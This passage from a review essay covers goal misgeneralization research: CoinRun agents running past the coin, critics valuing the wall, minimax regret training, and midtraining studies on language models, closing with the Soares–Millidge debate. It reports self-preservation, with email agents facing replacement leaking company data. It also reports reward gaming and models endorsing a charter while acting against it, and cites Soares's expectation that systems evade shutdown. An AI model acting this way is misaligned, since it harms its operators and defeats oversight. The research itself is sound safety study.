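Whether a task has a measurable result therefore matters more than whether the model is doing the task or judging it. A program can already mark tasks with a measurable result, as it did for the easy MATH problems, so a learned reward is most needed for tasks without one, where the evidence for good judgment is weakest. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* reports that small changes to the test set-up can reverse a model's verdict on whether an idea is new. A policy trained on such verdicts could raise its reward by presenting an idea differently, without finding a newer one.

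## CoinRun: an agent that kept its skill and pursued the wrong goal

A goal classifier or reward model keeps the objective separate from the policy, so an engineer can copy, test or retrain it. Many agents are trained with a reward function but deployed with only the policy, so their only goal is whatever the policy has learned to pursue. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a goal learned this way carries over to new environments as well as the agent's skills do.

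### The coin that moved

The main test used CoinRun, a simple video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, receives only the screen image, and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. In every training level the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall, but in the test levels it could be anywhere the agent could reach.

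The trained agent still crossed the test levels competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It did not ignore the coin entirely. Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident, and the trained agents hit the visible coin more often than that.

They call this failure goal misgeneralization, to separate it from a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. To make the distinction exact, they compare two explanations of a recorded attempt $\tau$. Either the agent was pursuing some reward $R$, or it was following some fixed rule $d$ that doesn't aim at anything:

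$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $\eta$ is the probability assigned to each reward or rule before observing the agent. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little true reward and $p_{\text{agent}}$ is on average the larger of the two. In a small grid world, this calculation gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour to a policy that walked to the goal's former location, and 7% to a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The sums quickly become too large to compute in complex environments, so the CoinRun diagnosis is based on watching the agent.

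The test required the agent's goal to generalize further than its skills. The training levels had varied obstacles but only one coin position. The test levels had new obstacles of the same kinds, but the coin was in a position the agent had never seen. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the failure became much rarer, and a higher percentage reduced it further.

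### Corners, colours and keys

In a maze game, a mouse trained with cheese always in the top right corner went there even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained mice with the cheese placed randomly within a region around that corner. As the region grew, the mice found cheese in the rest of the maze more often, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. So an agent can keep a substitute goal even when training sometimes contradicts it.

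Another game rewarded the agent for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was sensible. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. It sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

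In another maze test, position was not a factor. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem. The training reward did not distinguish "yellow things" from "lines", so neither choice fit the reward better, though the agent generalized by the wrong feature if the designer wanted lines.

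In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze to find the cause. The agents receive each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. Most agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as before, but many chose the line when it was green. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that an agent learns to find its goal through one particular channel, and that the choice of channel is arbitrary. Agents whose training differed only in the random seed had different preferences but were equally good at getting through the maze.

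In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring, then offered each agent every pair of 24 objects. Here shape usually mattered more than colour. The preferences were also fairly consistent. Brown and Young used the Bradley–Terry formula to score each object for each agent, and in 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Training hadn't required this consistency, since most agents had only ever met one object at a time.

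Most of these agents had trained on one goal and then on another. They kept preferring features of the earlier goal even when the later goal didn't share them. Swapping the order of two goals with a feature in common could change the final preferences considerably. An agent's latest reward function is therefore not enough to predict what it will pursue in a new environment.

### The critic valued the wall

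The CoinRun agent did contain a network that evaluated situations, because Langosco and colleagues trained it with PPO, an actor-critic method. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the value of each state. During training, PPO uses these estimates to calculate the advantage of each action and updates the actor to make actions with a positive advantage more likely. After training, the actor selects actions without using the critic.

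If evaluating generalizes better than acting, the critic's estimates should have tracked the coin even when the actor's behavior did not. Langosco and colleagues tested this on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

They then let the agent pass through the end wall. It did so all 114 times it reached the wall, and kept moving right. But the critic's value estimate typically peaked just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, and dropped once the agent had gone through. The actor had learned to go right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to being next to the wall. In training, going right, getting next to the wall and touching the coin all led to the same place, where the episode ended, so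 the agent had no experience that distinguished these goals.

The agent's learned critic therefore captured the intended goal no more reliably than its policy did. A new agent trained to reach the states that critic rated highest would probably have gone to stand by the wall.

This is still not a test of a learned reward function. A critic estimates future reward under the current policy, so even an accurate one depends on the dynamics and the agent's behavior. It resembles the shaping term that AIRL discards more than the state-only reward it keeps. Langosco and colleagues didn't fit a separate reward model to the same levels, and such a model might have done no better, because the coin and the wall appeared together whenever the agent earned its reward. The grid-world reward model that Michaud and colleagues studied failed in a similar way, by rewarding the absence of a visible goal block.

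The reward function was correct throughout and would have given an agent nothing for running past the coin to the end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) therefore uses the coin agent to illustrate a problem other than goal misspecification, which is when designers reward the wrong thing. The true reward stayed valid by definition when the coin moved, but the experiment provides no evidence in favour of learned rewards.

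### Making rare levels count

The success with 2% of levels suggests a cheap remedy, but that percentage isn't a general rule. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, show why a small share of corrective levels may not be enough. Suppose that the intended goal and a substitute goal conflict in a share $\alpha$ of the training levels, and that the score in each level lies between 0 and 1. A policy that perfectly pursues the substitute loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in these, so

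$$\text{average loss} \le \alpha$$

With $\alpha = 0.02$, such a policy scores within 0.02 of the best possible average. Training never finds the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.02 of the optimum, the resulting policy may pursue the wrong goal. Whether it does depends on which goal is easier for the network to learn, which the theorem doesn't cover. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states a similar result for any training that leaves two substantially different goals indistinguishable.

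Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose to minimize the largest loss in any level instead of the average loss:

$$\min_\pi \max_\theta \Big[ \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta) \Big]$$

where $\theta$ is a level and the bracket, called the regret, is the suboptimality of the policy $\pi$ there. However rare a conflicting level is, its full loss now counts. In practice, a second program searches for levels with high regret and gives the agent more of them to practise on. If a mouse always runs to the corner, the program selects levels where the cheese lies elsewhere.

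They tried this in three grid-world games. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, the agent pursued the wrong goal in two of the games until about 10% of levels were conflicting. In the third game, 1% was enough to prevent this. With the search, 1% was also enough in the cheese-in-the-corner game. The strongest version calculated the best possible score exactly and made edited copies of useful levels. It worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was conflicting.

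That version needs a program that can solve every level, which few real tasks have. When the same method had to estimate the best score from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests, because the agent rarely got a high score by chance and the estimates were poor. All the methods also require a reward function that is correct in the unusual levels, because they only help the policy learn the goal that the reward function specifies.

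### The same ambiguity in language models

Fine-tuning a language model on examples of good behaviour can likewise leave open which goal it learns. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on the same statements of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy had first been trained on documents that explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

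Midtraining, the same kind of training on explanatory documents, also reduced harmful behaviour in new situations. Li and colleagues had models act as a company's email agent that learns it may be replaced and could prevent this, for instance by leaking company information. Midtraining followed by fine-tuning on ordinary conversations cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning, without midtraining, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%.

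Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that such an effect can be easy to undo. Their models assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. One set of documents describes clerks who follow a charter, which shares out work by rules such as giving the next voyage to the crew with the fewest so far this year. Another set describes clerks who maximize profit by choosing the cheapest crew. After midtraining on one set or the other, each model trained on 8,192 example assignments in which both motives led to the same choice. Baines and colleagues then tested it on cases where the motives conflicted. In a second version, they replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the rival motive. The table shows how often the 110-billion-parameter model GLM-4.5-Air followed the motive from its documents:

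| Motive in the documents | All examples ambiguous | 2% favour the rival motive |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Maximize profit | 92% | 46% |

Unambiguous examples making up 2% of the training data were enough to correct the goal in CoinRun and to overturn it here. In both cases the rest of the data favoured neither goal, so a few examples that favoured one could have a large effect.

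Talking with the model would not have revealed the change. The version that followed the charter 13% of the time discussed and endorsed it about as much as the version that followed it 90% of the time. In a related experiment, a model trained by reinforcement learning sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning but then chose the cheapest crew.

Midtraining also had little effect when reinforcement learning replaced learning from examples. After reinforcement learning on ambiguous assignments without written reasoning, a charter-trained model followed the charter only 8 percentage points more often than a model trained without charter documents, compared with 34 points after learning from examples. Most of these results come from a single training run per condition, but OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) also reports fragile effects. In a model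 similar to o4-mini, the influence of documents about misbehaving AI systems tended to disappear after training on reasoning tasks.

A language-model agent can also show a mild attraction to keys. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent moving through a grid picked up a useless key in 17% of attempts, and in 67.3% when it could choose between two paths and one had the key. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. Unlike Langosco and colleagues' agent, it had not learned this attraction from a reward in the test game, and it reliably solved the version in which it needed the key.

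Agents can also lose a goal without any further training. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that recent models mostly kept to their assigned objective in a simulated stock-trading task, even under pressure. But when the record of earlier moves came from a weaker agent that had strayed from the objective, many of them strayed too. This differs from goal misgeneralization because it is caused by the model's context rather than by an ambiguous reward.

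### Do skills or goals generalize further?

CoinRun is a small example in a larger disagreement about advanced AI. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares argues that capabilities generalize further than alignment. He expects that once a system becomes general enough to master fields far outside its training, its skills will carry over to new domains but the goals its designers intended will not.

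Soares's main premise is that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because a simple logical structure underlies them. Training therefore tends to produce the same skills from many starting points. But those skills can serve many different goals, and no comparable pressure pushes the system towards the ones its designers intended. Soares compares this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but gave them hunger and sexual desire. When humans came to understand reproduction, they didn't adopt it as their overriding goal, and they invented condoms. He also expects a capable system to work around restrictions such as accepting shutdown, because these interfere with its goals.

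The essay *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* adds that feedback from the world corrects an AI system's faulty skills but not its faulty goals. If the system miscalculates a logarithm, the code that depends on it fails and the system can look for the mistake. If it has acquired a slightly wrong goal, it can pursue that goal successfully without any failure that would reveal the mistake.

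Beren Millidge argues the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He notes that reward models are often small additions to a large language model and need little training, and that language models have learned human values from text and already judge ethical questions about as well as people do. He also argues that judging is generally easier than doing, as checking a proof is easier than finding one, and that a judge can be cautious by treating anything unfamiliar as bad. He thinks most human problems come from people not knowing what they want or being unable to get it, and seldom from mistaking bad outcomes for good ones. He adds that children know what they want long before they can get it. Millidge concedes that unrestrained optimization can still exploit a reward model's errors.

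CoinRun looks like a small-scale example of what Soares describes, and it supports his premise that training can produce the right skills along with the wrong goal. But it offers no evidence that skills have a general advantage over goals, because the training levels varied the obstacles and kept the coin in one place. Varying the coin's position as well largely fixed the problem, so training did constrain the goal when the reward was correct and the levels distinguished between the possible goals. The agent also didn't learn during the test, so it had no chance to correct either its skills or its goal. Soares's claim is about far more general systems. He says that good answers to moral questions from present models would not count for much against it, and by the same standard a failure in a video game doesn't count for much in its favour.

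The experiment counts more strongly against two of Millidge's premises. Checking whether the agent has touched the coin is far easier than crossing the level, yet the critic didn't learn to check for the coin. An easy judgment doesn't help if another one fits the training data equally well. A critic also can't treat unfamiliar situations as bad unless it can recognize them. An end wall without a coin was a new situation, but the critic gave it a high value because it looked familiar.

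But the critic was trained on only one game, whereas Millidge has in mind reward models built on language models trained on a great deal of text about what people value. CoinRun doesn't test that premise or his claims about children and adults. In direct comparisons of judging and answering in language models, judging had only a small and uneven advantage.

The two essays also use "alignment" for different things. Millidge mostly means the ability to recognize what people value, and Soares means what the system pursues. The crew-assignment experiment separates these meanings, since a model could state and endorse the charter while usually choosing against it. A model's good judgment affects its behaviour only if something connects them, such as training a policy on the model's verdicts.

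A commenter on Soares's essay argues that evolution selects behaviour directly, whereas an AI system can learn a model of the world and a reward function separately, then use both to compute a plan. The commenter expects goals to generalize better in such a system, but not nearly well enough, because the reward function would still be learned from limited data that may contain systematic errors.

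*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of both positions, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much people supervise the system and how much it acts on its own. In CoinRun, for example, the researchers knew the agent was supposed to get the coin, noticed that it had run past it, and could add levels that taught it to get the coin. The agent had no reason to look for such levels itself, because reaching the end of the level was a success under the goal it had learned.
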